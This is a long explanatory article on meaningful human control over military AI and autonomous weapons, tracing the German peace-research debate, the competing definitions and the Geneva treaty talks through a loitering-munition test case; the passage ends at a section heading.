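# Meaningful human control over military AI and lethal decisions: the debate in German-language peace research

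## How AI enters a decision to kill, and who debates it in German

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for targets, to rank them and, in some weapons, to attack them. Many researchers and some governments call for meaningful human control, a standard that requires people to understand, judge and be able to stop a use of force well enough to answer for it. States have discussed the issue at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Germany has its own debate, much of it in peace research, a field that grew out of disputes over nuclear arms in the 1950s and now advises the federal government on war and armaments.

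### One strike, step by step

An attack comes late in a long staff process called the targeting cycle. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published doctrines into four phases. Commanders set goals; staff identify and list targets and pick the means of attack; a unit carries out the mission; and analysts assess the result.

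For targets that appear during an operation, soldiers use a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It is colloquially called the "kill chain", according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference text. The wording of the sequence goes back to Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, who predicted in 1996 that early in the next century armed forces would be able to find, fix or track, and target any moving object on the ground or at sea. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts.

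Before anyone can attack a rocket launcher hidden under a camouflage net at the edge of a village, someone has to find it. Software can already recognise camouflage nets in a video feed and alert the operator. German researchers describe this use in *Rüstungsdynamiken* (2026), the chapter on arms dynamics in the Friedensgutachten, a yearly "peace report". If the target is a person, the software may search data instead of images and flag someone whose daily habits correlate with those of people already under suspicion. People still decide where to look and which patterns should trigger an alarm.

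The next step is identification. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2022), Italy places positive identification of fleeting targets at the "fix" step. Software can tell a launcher from a lorry, with some rate of error, by matching a shape or radar echo to a stored class of objects. This does not settle whether anyone may attack the launcher, which could be a wreck or have a crew trying to surrender. In *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a brief for the German parliament, the Bundestag's office of technology assessment (TAB) argued that such a judgement requires a wider picture of the situation and a reading of the opponent's behaviour and intentions. It doubted that autonomous weapons would manage this in the foreseeable future. The doubt is six years old, but it concerned intentions, so better shape recognition alone does not remove it.

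People have less to do during tracking. Software updates the target's position, and staff decide how long to keep watching. According to press reports, at least one army has used mobile-phone locations to alert operators when a listed person reached a given place.

The staff then have to choose which target to attack, when, and with which weapon. Programs can rank targets, compare courses of action and show which weapons are available and suitable. They can also calculate the expected harm to civilians, as the article *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing the right munition for a given target, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war. The staff still weigh these options, but the ranking affects which targets they look at.

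The law and most military rules expect a person at the approval step. Grünwald and Kehl (2020) found in TAB's full report, *Autonome Waffensysteme*, that automation was already used for search, tracking, prioritising and even timing an attack, while a commander or operator selected the target, decided on the attack and released the weapon. The 2026 finding in the Friedensgutachten is slightly weaker, placing the decision "mostly" with a human, although armies have for years been able to hand it over completely to machines.

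During an attack, a guided missile usually steers to an object or point that people have chosen beforehand. A few weapons select the specific target themselves. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. People choose the search area and the kind of target, and the Harpy selects an individual radar by detecting its signals, then locates and destroys it.

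Last, analysts assess what the strike did. Software can help them estimate the damage and draft the report, and their findings inform the next round of targeting.

In practice, the phases overlap, run backwards or happen at once. Blanchard and Bruun trace the decision to use force to the first three of their four phases, not only to the moment of firing. The officer who approves the strike on the launcher therefore relies on dozens of earlier choices. Colleagues made some of them, and programmers made others years before, when they decided what the software would treat as a launcher.

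### Autonomy in the weapon and advice to the staff

AI can enter a decision to kill in the weapon or at headquarters. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. At headquarters, a decision-support system proposes targets, priorities or courses of action to a person who formally decides.

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support by who makes the particular decision. With an autonomous weapon, people decide in advance and in general terms ("radars of this type, in this area, for the next two hours"), and the machine applies that decision to a single object. With decision support, a person reads the output and makes the particular decision. Autonomous weapons therefore belong only to the execution phase, whereas decision support is already used at stages from drawing up target lists to assessing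 damage. Its use for setting a campaign's overall goals is still mostly an aspiration.

The two also fail differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer's lorry for a launcher attacks it unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Precautions for the weapon consist of limits on target type, area and duration, and a way to abort. With the software, preventing harm depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore its output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes this harder.

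Armies also have different reasons for wanting autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. A weapon that needs no radio link can operate where the enemy jams communications, and it reacts without waiting for a human operator. Decision-support systems help process more surveillance data than any staff could read.

A weapon does not need AI to be autonomous. A landmine that explodes under a certain weight also acts without an operator, and TAB used that example to show how hard it is to define autonomy purely by how a weapon operates, because "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" form a continuum with no sharp borders. The same system can also be either decision support or an autonomous weapon, depending on its mode. In the US Patriot air-defence system's manual mode, the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, while in auto-fire mode the system engages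 it independently. Some lawyers distrust the distinction for another reason. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* rejects the assumption that such software merely assists, because armies increasingly use it in identifying, selecting and nominating targets.

Diplomats and researchers have settled on the term "critical functions" for selecting and engaging a target, as distinct from navigation, flight or sensing. Few people worry about a drone that finds its own way home, and according to the Friedensgutachten, autonomy has so far mainly concerned such uncritical tasks as navigation, route planning and the coordination of swarms. States disagree about which functions are critical. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that India, Japan and Singapore want to include only weapons that identify,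 select and engage targets. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others reply that selection already includes identification and that adding "identify" could narrow the scope too far. The dispute is about which existing weapons, such as guided missiles, a future agreement would cover.

A second set of terms describes a person's role in an attack. If a person is in the loop, each attack needs their approval. A person on the loop can only supervise and veto. If people are out of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack after activation. A Patriot crew is in the loop in manual mode and at best on the loop in auto-fire mode.

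The phrases are handy but crude. Grünwald and Kehl object to the common assumption that control is secure as long as a human triggers the weapon. They consider this formula far too coarse to settle who is the author of an act, and who is responsible for it, once people work with increasingly capable machines. In the example of the launcher at the village, an officer who has watched the site for an hour and an officer who clicks on the top entry of a list after ten seconds are both in the loop.

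### What the law asks of whoever orders the strike

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, rests on three principles that recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to target only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians and civilian property is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to choose the means that will harm civilians least.

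For the launcher, distinction depends on identification, proportionality on who lives in the nearest houses, and precautions on the choice of munition and timing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that these rules cover every means of warfare, including AI, and that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. It lists autonomous weapons and decision support as separate concerns.

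### Peace research and preventive arms control

Peace research studies the causes, forms and consequences of conflict and violence, and ways to prevent, contain or end them. This roughly follows the definition in *Empfehlungen zur Weiterentwicklung der Friedens- und Konfliktforschung* (2019), a review of the field by the Wissenschaftsrat, Germany's science council. Political scientists form the core of the field, which also includes lawyers and sociologists. Physicists were involved from the start. In the late 1950s, leading nuclear physicists, including Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, opposed the federal government's plan to arm the Bundeswehr, the West German armed forces, with nuclear weapons. The first research groups, in Hamburg and Heidelberg, studied the likely effects of a war on German soil, among other things.

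In the 1970s the field split over the meaning of "violence". "Traditional" peace researchers understood peace roughly as the absence of war and worked on preventing and settling conflicts between states. "Critical" peace researchers adopted the Norwegian scholar Johan Galtung's notion of structural violence and looked for the causes of conflict in the social order, with some looking to capitalism itself. The Wissenschaftsrat considers that this dispute has been over since the 1980s and that peace researchers have largely overcome their old hostility towards security studies. This is a fair description of the institutes, but the critical tradition continues outside them and supplies one of the main positions on military AI.

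The physicists contributed preventive arms control to the field, which means limiting weapons or military technologies that armed forces have not yet introduced. *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* (Altmann 2026) explains why peace researchers use it. A state can regulate a dangerous technology within its borders and punish those who break the rules, but no authority can do this between states. Each state therefore arms for its own defence, its neighbours see a threat and arm in turn, and all of them end up less secure. States can escape this by agreeing to mutual limits in a treaty, which is easier before generals have come to depend on the weapon.

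Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund, sets out four steps:

1. Scientists work out what the technology could do: its properties, how its effects spread, what it does to a target.
2. They ask how armed forces would probably use it, against what, and with what side effects.
3. They test it against fixed criteria. Would it undermine existing treaties or violate humanitarian law? Would it make a crisis less stable, speed up an arms race, spread easily to others, or endanger people, the environment or society?
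4. If even one answer is bad, they draft possible limits and ways of verifying that states keep to them.

Preventive arms control has a respectable but thin record. Altmann finds preventive elements in the nuclear test-ban treaties, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, but concedes that they did little to slow the general race for better weapons. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited missile defences, which scientists had publicly warned against, but did not stop missiles with multiple warheads from spreading. Altmann calls present conditions "extremely unfavorable".

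AI makes arms control harder because the same models that steer traffic or improve a factory can also recognise targets. The Friedensgutachten points out that a treaty would have to control abstract functions instead of products, which it considers barely practicable. It still concludes that arms control must become more preventive, with legal and ethical requirements built in during development, though this is in some tension with its doubts about controlling functions.

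In 2019 the Wissenschaftsrat found that the natural-science branch of peace research had suffered a glaring loss of expertise just as politicians were asking for more advice. The field has begun to rebuild some of that expertise. The Hamburg institute IFSH started a project on arms control and new technologies that same year, the largest arms-control project ever funded in Germany, and Altmann reports new professorships in physics and computer science.

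### Who takes part

Four institutes jointly publish the Friedensgutachten, a report that has appeared every year since 1987: the Bonn International Centre for Conflict Studies (BICC), the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH), the Institute for Development and Peace at the University of Duisburg-Essen (INEF) and the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, formerly HSFK). After the press conference for the Friedensgutachten (2026), the institutes were to present it in the Chancellery, the office of the federal president, the ministries and the parliamentary groups, so its readers include the people who buy the weapons. The 2026 chapter on military technology has eleven authors, eight from PRIF and three from IFSH.

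The critical groups are smaller and closer to the peace movement. The Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI, "information centre on militarisation") in Tübingen follows German and European armament from an openly anti-militarist standpoint. Members of the Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF, "forum of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility") bring technical knowledge of the software to the debate. The quarterly *Wissenschaft und Frieden* ("science and peace") carries work by both these groups and the institutes. In 2001 it published the first results on preventive arms control from a research network to which Altmann belonged.

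Institutions outside peace research also take part in the debate. The Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP) in Berlin advises government and parliament on foreign and security policy. Scholars at the Bundeswehr's two universities, in Munich and Hamburg, have the usual academic freedom. Studies such as Metis' *Konventionelle Rüstungskontrolle und neue Technologien* (2020), from Munich, carry a notice that they do not represent the position of the Bundeswehr or the defence ministry. The German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies (GIDS) in Hamburg links one of these universities with the college that trains staff officers. The churches contribute through military ethics, mainly through zebis, a Catholic centre for ethical education in the armed forces that publishes the journal *Ethik und Militär*.

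These participants hold three different views. Anti-militarist researchers argue that people are already losing effective say over individual attacks, escalation and the arming process, and call this a loss of control (Kontrollverlust). Arms-control researchers, many of them at the four institutes, think human control is under pressure and want binding rules to protect it. Security scholars and officers believe that engineers and commanders can build control into weapons, training and the chain of command.

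Several authors have collaborated across these divisions. Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler, then at SWP, the University of Giessen and BICC respectively, wrote together about preventive arms control. Altmann has urged the Bundestag to support a graded ban on autonomous weapons or a requirement for meaningful human control, but he wrote his 2017 article on how such weapons affect strategic stability with Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich.

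## What meaningful human control requires

The requirement that Altmann put to the Bundestag goes back to a policy paper published in April 2013 by Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. The paper, *Killer Robots* (2013), examines the British government's position on armed robots. Ministers had promised parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the defence ministry called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, and thought this could be entirely legal. The paper points out that a human sets some parameters of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon. A promise of human control alone therefore excludes very little, so Article 36 asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

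It named three minimum requirements. Operators and planners need to know about the target area, why an object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects there. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but control is no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need someone to consider the target and its surroundings in time.

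Article 36 did not condemn every automatic weapon. Some ships already carried guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically, and some artillery munitions find their targets with their own sensors. Those who consider such weapons lawful argue that the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and decides where and for how long it works. Article 36 objected that the ministry had given no guidance on setting these limits. Article 36 (2015) added in a later briefing that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer indicates it. Elsewhere, Article 36 defines the standard as legal decision-making and "deliberative moral reasoning" by people for each attack, which is much stricter than a positive action by an informed operator.

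Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, took up the idea before the Human Rights Council, asking that people "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. It then entered the Geneva talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, an SWP paper by Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), credits Article 36 with making the phrase an important building block in those talks. In 2019 the CCW states settled on "human-machine interaction", an umbrella term that let every delegation keep its own wording.

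German authors have not agreed on a translation of "meaningful human control". "Bedeutsame menschliche Kontrolle" ("significant human control") is closest to the English. "Wirksame" ("effective") stresses whether a person can still change the outcome, and "maßgebliche" ("decisive") stresses whether that person's judgement determines it. An officer who can abort an attack but does not know what the weapon is tracking has a kind of effective control, but hardly decisive control. The federal government uses different wording, promising to work for the outlawing of autonomous weapons "die der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind" ("that are beyond human disposal"). This is a weak standard, since one could say that a weapon is at someone's disposal if they can launch it and call it back. Dahlmann and colleagues add that the promised outlawing need not mean a legally binding ban.

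### What the rival wordings commit a state to

The United States prefers the word "judgment". Its defence department requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this is a requirement on design, a commander can exercise that judgment before launch, and nobody has to approve the particular target. Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, complain that the department had not tried to define "appropriate".

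The American wording has a serious argument behind it. Dahlmann and colleagues explain that US diplomats understand "control" as direct manual intervention, which can get in the way of an operation. The diplomats care about whether the commander's intention takes effect on the battlefield, and autonomous functions may help with that. A missile that corrects its own aim may hit the intended target more reliably than a gunner under fire. But the argument works only if the commander formed a sound intention about the specific target, and the wording leaves open how much the commander has to know.

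UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports that Britain chose "context-appropriate human involvement" and called weapons that identify, select and attack targets without it unacceptable. Involvement is weaker than control, because people can be involved in an attack they cannot stop.

Germany's delegation in Geneva has described human control mostly in terms of knowledge. The operator must know enough about the weapon, the target's surroundings and how the two will interact, and must be able to trust the weapon to act as intended, but does not strictly need constant physical control. In 2022 Germany, France and five other European states proposed to ban fully autonomous weapons and to regulate autonomy below that threshold so that people keep control over the use of force. Dahlmann (2023) notes in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, a statement to a Bundestag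 subcommittee, that the seven states left much of the practical detail to further work at home.

The Geneva drafts have since joined "judgement" and "control", for good reason. An officer who weighed everything properly at launch lacks control if he can do nothing when a school bus turns up, and someone who has control may still press a button by reflex, without judgement. The CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) used the formula "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but its drafts differed in how strongly they required it. The draft of November 2024 would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without such judgement and control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A year later, in the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), judgement and control were "needed" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with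 the law, and states "should" ensure them through a list of measures.

In September 2026, 128 states agreed on a final text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The chair of the talks described a requirement of "control and human judgment", without the word "meaningful", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia called human control important for obeying the law and wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Türkiye had already said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the words create no standard beyond existing law and do not demand constant direct control in every phase. That reading is hard to reconcile with the drafting history, because in the winter of 2025–26 the chair had moved the formula from the section on existing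 law to the one on obligations specific to these weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains.

Campaigners still use the word "meaningful". In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the international coalition Stop Killer Robots told delegates that there can be no meaningful responsibility without meaningful human control. During the last session, the UN disarmament office UNODA listed a side event on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

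### A test case

Suppose an army sends one loitering munition over a circle of open country about eight kilometres across, or 50 square kilometres, for two hours. It carries a library of enemy air-defence radar signals and dives into the first vehicle whose signal matches. The crew can recall it by radio, but they neither see nor approve the target beforehand. A lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour crosses the area in twelve minutes, so what the staff knew about traffic at launch may be out of date long before the two hours end.

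Then the army sends the same weapon, with the same settings, over a town. At 2,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, 100,000 people live in the 50 square kilometres beneath it.

In both places, the munition counts as an autonomous weapon under the text agreed in Geneva. The chair explained that a weapon still fits the description if people specify a class of targets and the weapon selects the individual target. This does not apply if the staff have already singled out a particular formation.

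The attack in open country probably meets the three requirements that Article 36 set out in 2013. Planners can survey the area, the launch is a positive action, the commander answers for the result, and a single warhead means a single attack. The attack over the town does not meet the information requirement, because the planners cannot know who will be standing next to the vehicle ninety minutes later. The stricter definition, which requires moral reasoning for each attack, is harder to apply, because in open country somebody did reason before launch, but about a kind of vehicle rather than the specific one the weapon hit.

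### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft ethicists Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out a philosophical theory of meaningful human control. They observed that the principle had wide support, but that engineers and policy-makers lacked an account detailed enough to work from. Like Grünwald and Kehl, they thought that having a person in the loop was not enough, because that person may misjudge what the machine can do or be psychologically unable to respond properly under the circumstances.

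They started from the philosophy of free will, in particular the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions, like everything else, have causes. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's version of this view, people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Someone who reaches for a glass, but would stop on learning that it held poison, controls the movement, unlike someone whose arm jerks in a spasm.

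Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to people who act through machines and proposed two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace the system's actions back to at least one person involved in its design or operation who has a proper technical and moral understanding of it. Neither condition requires an operator at the moment of attack, so even a highly autonomous weapon can be under meaningful human control. A weapon may also fall short of that standard despite being fired by a human operator, if the operator is overwhelmed.

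The commander of the loitering munition wants to destroy air defences and spare civilians, but the munition responds only to a signal. Amoroso and colleagues say that the similar Harpy cannot tell a radar in an anti-aircraft position from one on the roof of a school. Tracking fails over the town because the munition cannot respond to the commander's aim of sparing civilians. Tracing may well succeed, since a trained commander who knew about this limitation and launched anyway is clearly responsible. Tracing is therefore not enough without tracking, because even a reckless attack can be fully traceable.

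Open country is the harder case for this theory. The munition would not respond there either if the radar crew raised a white flag or an ambulance stopped beside them. It meets the tracking condition only if "the system" includes the staff, who chose a place and time in which such events were very unlikely. If engineers apply the condition to the munition alone, the munition will fail it everywhere.

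### Control by design and control in use

Dahlmann and colleagues approach the question from the perspective of procurement and operations, asking what people should control and who should control it. One can consider the moment of attack, the longer process of choosing targets, the whole life of the product, or only the effects. Their answer builds on the work of iPRAW, an expert panel funded by the German foreign office, in which the three authors had a leading part. They argue that at least one person must understand the situation and be able to intervene. Engineers must design the weapon to allow both (control by design), and soldiers must be able to do both during the operation (control in use).

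For the munition, control by design covers which signals go in the library, the recall channel, and what the display shows the crew. Control in use depends on fresh reconnaissance and on a crew with the time and training to act on it. A recall button is of little use to a crew that cannot see what the weapon is about to hit, and even a well-informed crew cannot recall the weapon if the engineers left out the radio link. Dahlmann told the Bundestag that interfaces and training data shape what users can do later, and that arms companies had so far largely decided for themselves how to design the human role.

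Design also affects what people believe they understand. In *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) point to the filters that sort sensor data before it reaches an operator or commander. The two researchers doubt that this person exercises significant control if nobody can control how the filters sort the data, even if the person has many buttons to press.

According to Dahlmann and colleagues, how closely people must supervise a weapon depends on three factors that affect one another: the parameters of the attack (such as the target description and the time frame), the target's surroundings, and the interaction between human and machine. If the weapon operates for days over a large area and may affect civilians, people must follow it closely so that they can react to unforeseen events and revise their legal assessment. A system that shoots down missiles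 on the high seas needs less supervision than one meant to keep combatants from crossing a land border. Dahlmann and colleagues accept that MANTIS, the Bundeswehr's gun system against incoming rockets and shells, is sufficiently under human control in many settings, even in the mode without human intervention.

By this reasoning, the munition meets the standard for meaningful human control in open country if the reconnaissance is recent and the recall link works. It does not meet the standard over the town, because it needs close supervision there and the crew has no picture of the area.

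### Limits on target, area and time

Diplomats have looked for requirements that are easier to write into a treaty. The draft of December 2025 lists restrictions on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope, and the number of engagements that a weapon may carry out on its own. The weapon must not significantly change its mission parameters without a human, for instance by learning during an operation. People must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. States should also confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

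A lawyer or an inspector can check many of these limits by reading an order. The munition meets all of them, even over the town: one type of target, two hours, 50 square kilometres, one engagement and a recall signal. The two cases differ only under a more general clause, which requires users to be able to anticipate and control the effects adequately. That clause contains no figures, so the draft does not settle how many hours are too many or how many people may live inside the perimeter.

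A restriction on the kind of target goes further. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to allow autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military objective, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of commuters when the weapon arrives. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, and the ICRC protested when the July 2026 draft left it out. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that react to people or have people as their target profile.

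The munition would meet both conditions because it reacts to the signals of military radars, even though soldiers sit in the vehicle. But the ICRC's additions cover only what the weapon hits, not what stands beside it. Protecting the town therefore depends on limiting the setting in which the weapon is used, and that limit is the hardest of these to express as a number.

### The five levels of the Böll report

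Amoroso and colleagues grade the person's part in the attack. They adapted a ten-step scale that engineers had drawn up in 1978 for supervising machines in general, and reduced it to five levels:

1. A person deliberates about the target before every attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
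5. Software selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

At level 1 the person knows the target area at the time of the attack, has enough time to judge whether the strike is necessary and proportionate, and can stop it quickly. The authors want armies to aim for this whenever possible. Level 2 can be acceptable if the person can assess each option, but people are tempted to take the top entry in a ranked list. At level 3 the person only approves the computer's recommendation, and automation bias sets in. The report cites an experiment on the control of Tomahawk missiles. When the computer was wrong, operators who only approved its recommendation did worse than those who chose from a list.

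Amoroso and colleagues reject level 4 because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, which reverses the law's presumption in favour of civilians. They also reject level 5, except that systems such as MANTIS may fire on their own at incoming munitions when there is no time for a human to step in. Such a system must protect a fixed base, operate in a predictable environment with little risk to civilians, be constantly supervised with a quick way to shut it down, and be designed so that it is nearly impossible to use against people. The exception would no longer apply if MANTIS were connected to artillery that automatically fired back at the place a mortar shell came from, because the attackers might have set up the mortar in a residential area and fired it by remote control.

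The minimum for everything else is level 3. This is an odd choice, because the report's own evidence shows how poorly people perform at that level. It is probably a concession to what armies could be persuaded to accept, and it makes the quality of the approval crucial.

According to the article *Humanity in War* (*Ethik und Militär*, 2024), two of the five authors, Amoroso and Tamburrini, later described the human's role by its functions. A person should be able to prevent malfunctions from doing harm ("fail-safe actor"), bear legal accountability ("accountability attractor"), and make the decisions over life and death ("moral agency enactor"). Some of these functions can be fulfilled without the others. The crew of the loitering munition can act as a fail-safe with their recall signal if they notice in time that something is wrong, and the commander is accountable, but nobody makes a decision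 about the particular people in the vehicle.

The munition belongs at level 5 of the five-level scale, whether it is used over the town or over open country. Because it targets vehicles with people inside, the exception does not cover it, and the report rules it out in both places.

Dahlmann and Dickow distrust grading altogether. Like TAB, they see no sharp borders between degrees of autonomy, and they add that assistance software blurs these borders further. Amoroso and colleagues can answer that they grade human control rather than the machine's autonomy, and that they mean their levels as a basis for discussion. This answers only part of the criticism, because an operator at level 1 who sees only pre-filtered data may have less control than that level implies.

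### Where the tests disagree

The differences become clearer if the munition over the town now has to send a picture and wait for an operator to approve the dive.

| Test | Open country, no approval | Town, no approval | Town, operator approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, requirements of 2013 | Probably passes | Fails on information | Passes if the operator learns enough about the surroundings |
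| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Passes if the staff count as part of the system | Fails on tracking | Passes if the operator can recognise civilians and react |
| Design and use (Dahlmann and colleagues) | Passes with fresh reconnaissance and a working recall link | Fails | Passes if picture and time allow real understanding |
| Limits of December 2025 (GGE on LAWS) | Passes | Meets the listed limits, probably fails on foreseeable effects | Passes if the effects are foreseeable |
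| Five levels (Amoroso and colleagues) | Fails (level 5) | Fails (level 5) | Meets the minimum (level 3) |

The Böll report is the strictest on open country and, at least in its minimum, the most lenient on the town with an approving operator. Both results arise because its levels measure who acts last before the attack, while the other tests give more weight to what people know and foresee. The underlying dispute is whether a decision about a class of objects, limited to a given place and time, can count as a decision about the one object that the weapon finds.

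One argument for counting this as meaningful human control is that soldiers have always fired at things they could not see, and an operator's approval adds little when the target is a clear radar signal in an empty plain. But the plain may not stay empty. Dahlmann and Dickow warn that people tend to generalise from simple settings without civilians, and that events on the ground or the enemy's tactics can prove the assumption wrong. An opponent who knows which signals the munition detects could park a radar next to a village clinic. There is plenty of time for that in two hours but hardly any in ten minutes, so for such short missions the contextual tests seem right and the Böll report too rigid. The longer the weapon circles, the stronger the case for the report's rule, because a person who looks at the target at the end does not depend on a forecast made at the start.

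### Whether the phrase is too vague to bind anyone

If careful people can apply the same standard to the same weapon and reach opposite results, the standard may not bind anyone. Dahlmann and colleagues subtitled their paper "consensus on the concept, lack of clarity on how to put it into practice" and named this as one reason the talks had stalled. *Humanity in War* acknowledges that the term means something to everyone and leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgement and control" means in September 2025, after more than a decade of talks.

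The vagueness causes practical problems. Germany, France and Spain were planning a joint air combat system, but in 2021 they had not agreed on how far it should be allowed to act on its own. In a NATO operation, American forces might use highly automated procedures that Germans consider unlawful. A government can also benefit from an unclear standard. Russia, for example, readily supports human control as long as every state decides for itself what that means.

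The usual reply is that the standard has to vary. A gun that shoots down rockets over a field camp needs different supervision from a drone that hunts vehicles near houses, and a single rule would either be too lax for the drone or make the gun useless. Dahlmann and colleagues therefore think that no final definition can suit every operation, and Amoroso and colleagues write that no single standard fits all weapon systems. *Humanity in War* treats control as a matter of degree, with more required for more dangerous and more autonomous weapons. It also reports that the legal scholar Kwik tried to keep the criteria from multiplying by reducing them to five: awareness of the weapon and its setting, matching the weapon to the intended effect, control over the context, predictability, and accountability.

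The law of war offers some support for this reply, because the rule of proportionality is just as open and states still regard it as binding. As Article 36 observed in its 2013 paper, nobody can say exactly where harm to civilians becomes excessive, and the rule requires a moral judgement each time. However, lawyers can measure the decision against the standard of the "reasonable military commander", which international bodies have applied to real bombing campaigns. Nobody has yet worked out what a reasonable operator of an autonomous weapon would insist on knowing before launch.

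The reply therefore justifies a sliding scale, but only one with a lower limit. A standard can vary with context and still be binding if it rules out some uses in every context and someone other than the user can check the rest. The Böll report sets a lower limit, though perhaps in the wrong place. The three factors of Dahlmann and colleagues explain why some cases need closer supervision than others, but they do not set a threshold. In 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow asked the German government to spell out what it meant by human control, for instance in a strategy paper from the defence ministry. Four years later Dahlmann told the Bundestag that national guidance still consisted essentially of two sentences in the coalition agreement.

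## The view that human control is already being lost

While diplomats and ethicists are still debating how much human control is enough, anti-militarist researchers in Germany believe that armies are already fighting with less than any of the proposed standards would allow. Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI) sets out this view most compactly in the institute's *Krieg, KI und Kontrollverlust* (2025) ("War, AI and loss of control"). He opens by rejecting the proverb that everything is allowed in war. Not everything is allowed, he says, but people do almost all of it anyway.

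### Marischka's argument

Marischka first argues that armies establish new practices before anyone has made rules for them. He concedes that the rule of proportionality does not expressly say a human must do the weighing. But hardly anyone argues that a computer may do it, and nobody has worked out how that would work. In his view, Israel settled the question in practice by bombing targets in Gaza that software had selected and people had barely checked, and its allies helped by keeping quiet. In Ukraine, new practices are taking hold in small daily steps, as both sides turn to drones that can find their own targets when jamming cuts the radio link.

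Once a war is under way, anyone who stops to reflect or regulate gives up an advantage in what each side sees as a legitimate fight for its existence. New drone models reach the front almost daily, the other side finds a countermeasure, and the lessons go straight into mass production. In *Künstliche Intelligenz zieht in den Krieg* (2021), Hans-Jörg Kreowski and Aaron Lye, computer scientists in Bremen and members of FIfF, describe the same pressure between states in peacetime. They write that every side thinks AI can guarantee superiority and none wants to fall behind, so all of them keep spending.

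Marischka adds that nobody may notice when a weapon becomes autonomous. A manufacturer can raise a drone's autonomy with a simple software update while the drone is in a depot. Kreowski and Lye, in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Dienst des Militärs*, suspect that such software may already be installed on various unmanned systems, though armies have activated it in a few cases at most. Arms inspectors can't detect the update by sight, as they can count missiles, because it doesn't change the drone's appearance.

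German drone companies have proposed a "drone wall" of tens of thousands of reconnaissance and attack drones along NATO's eastern flank, and say they are building the capacity to make thousands or even tens of thousands a month. For Marischka, these numbers leave no doubt that the companies no longer intend people to steer or seriously supervise each drone.

"Kontrollverlust" here can mean that people lose control over a single attack, over the escalation of a war, or over which weapons their country acquires. Marischka switches freely between these three kinds of loss, but the evidence for each is different.

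### Whether large numbers rule out supervision

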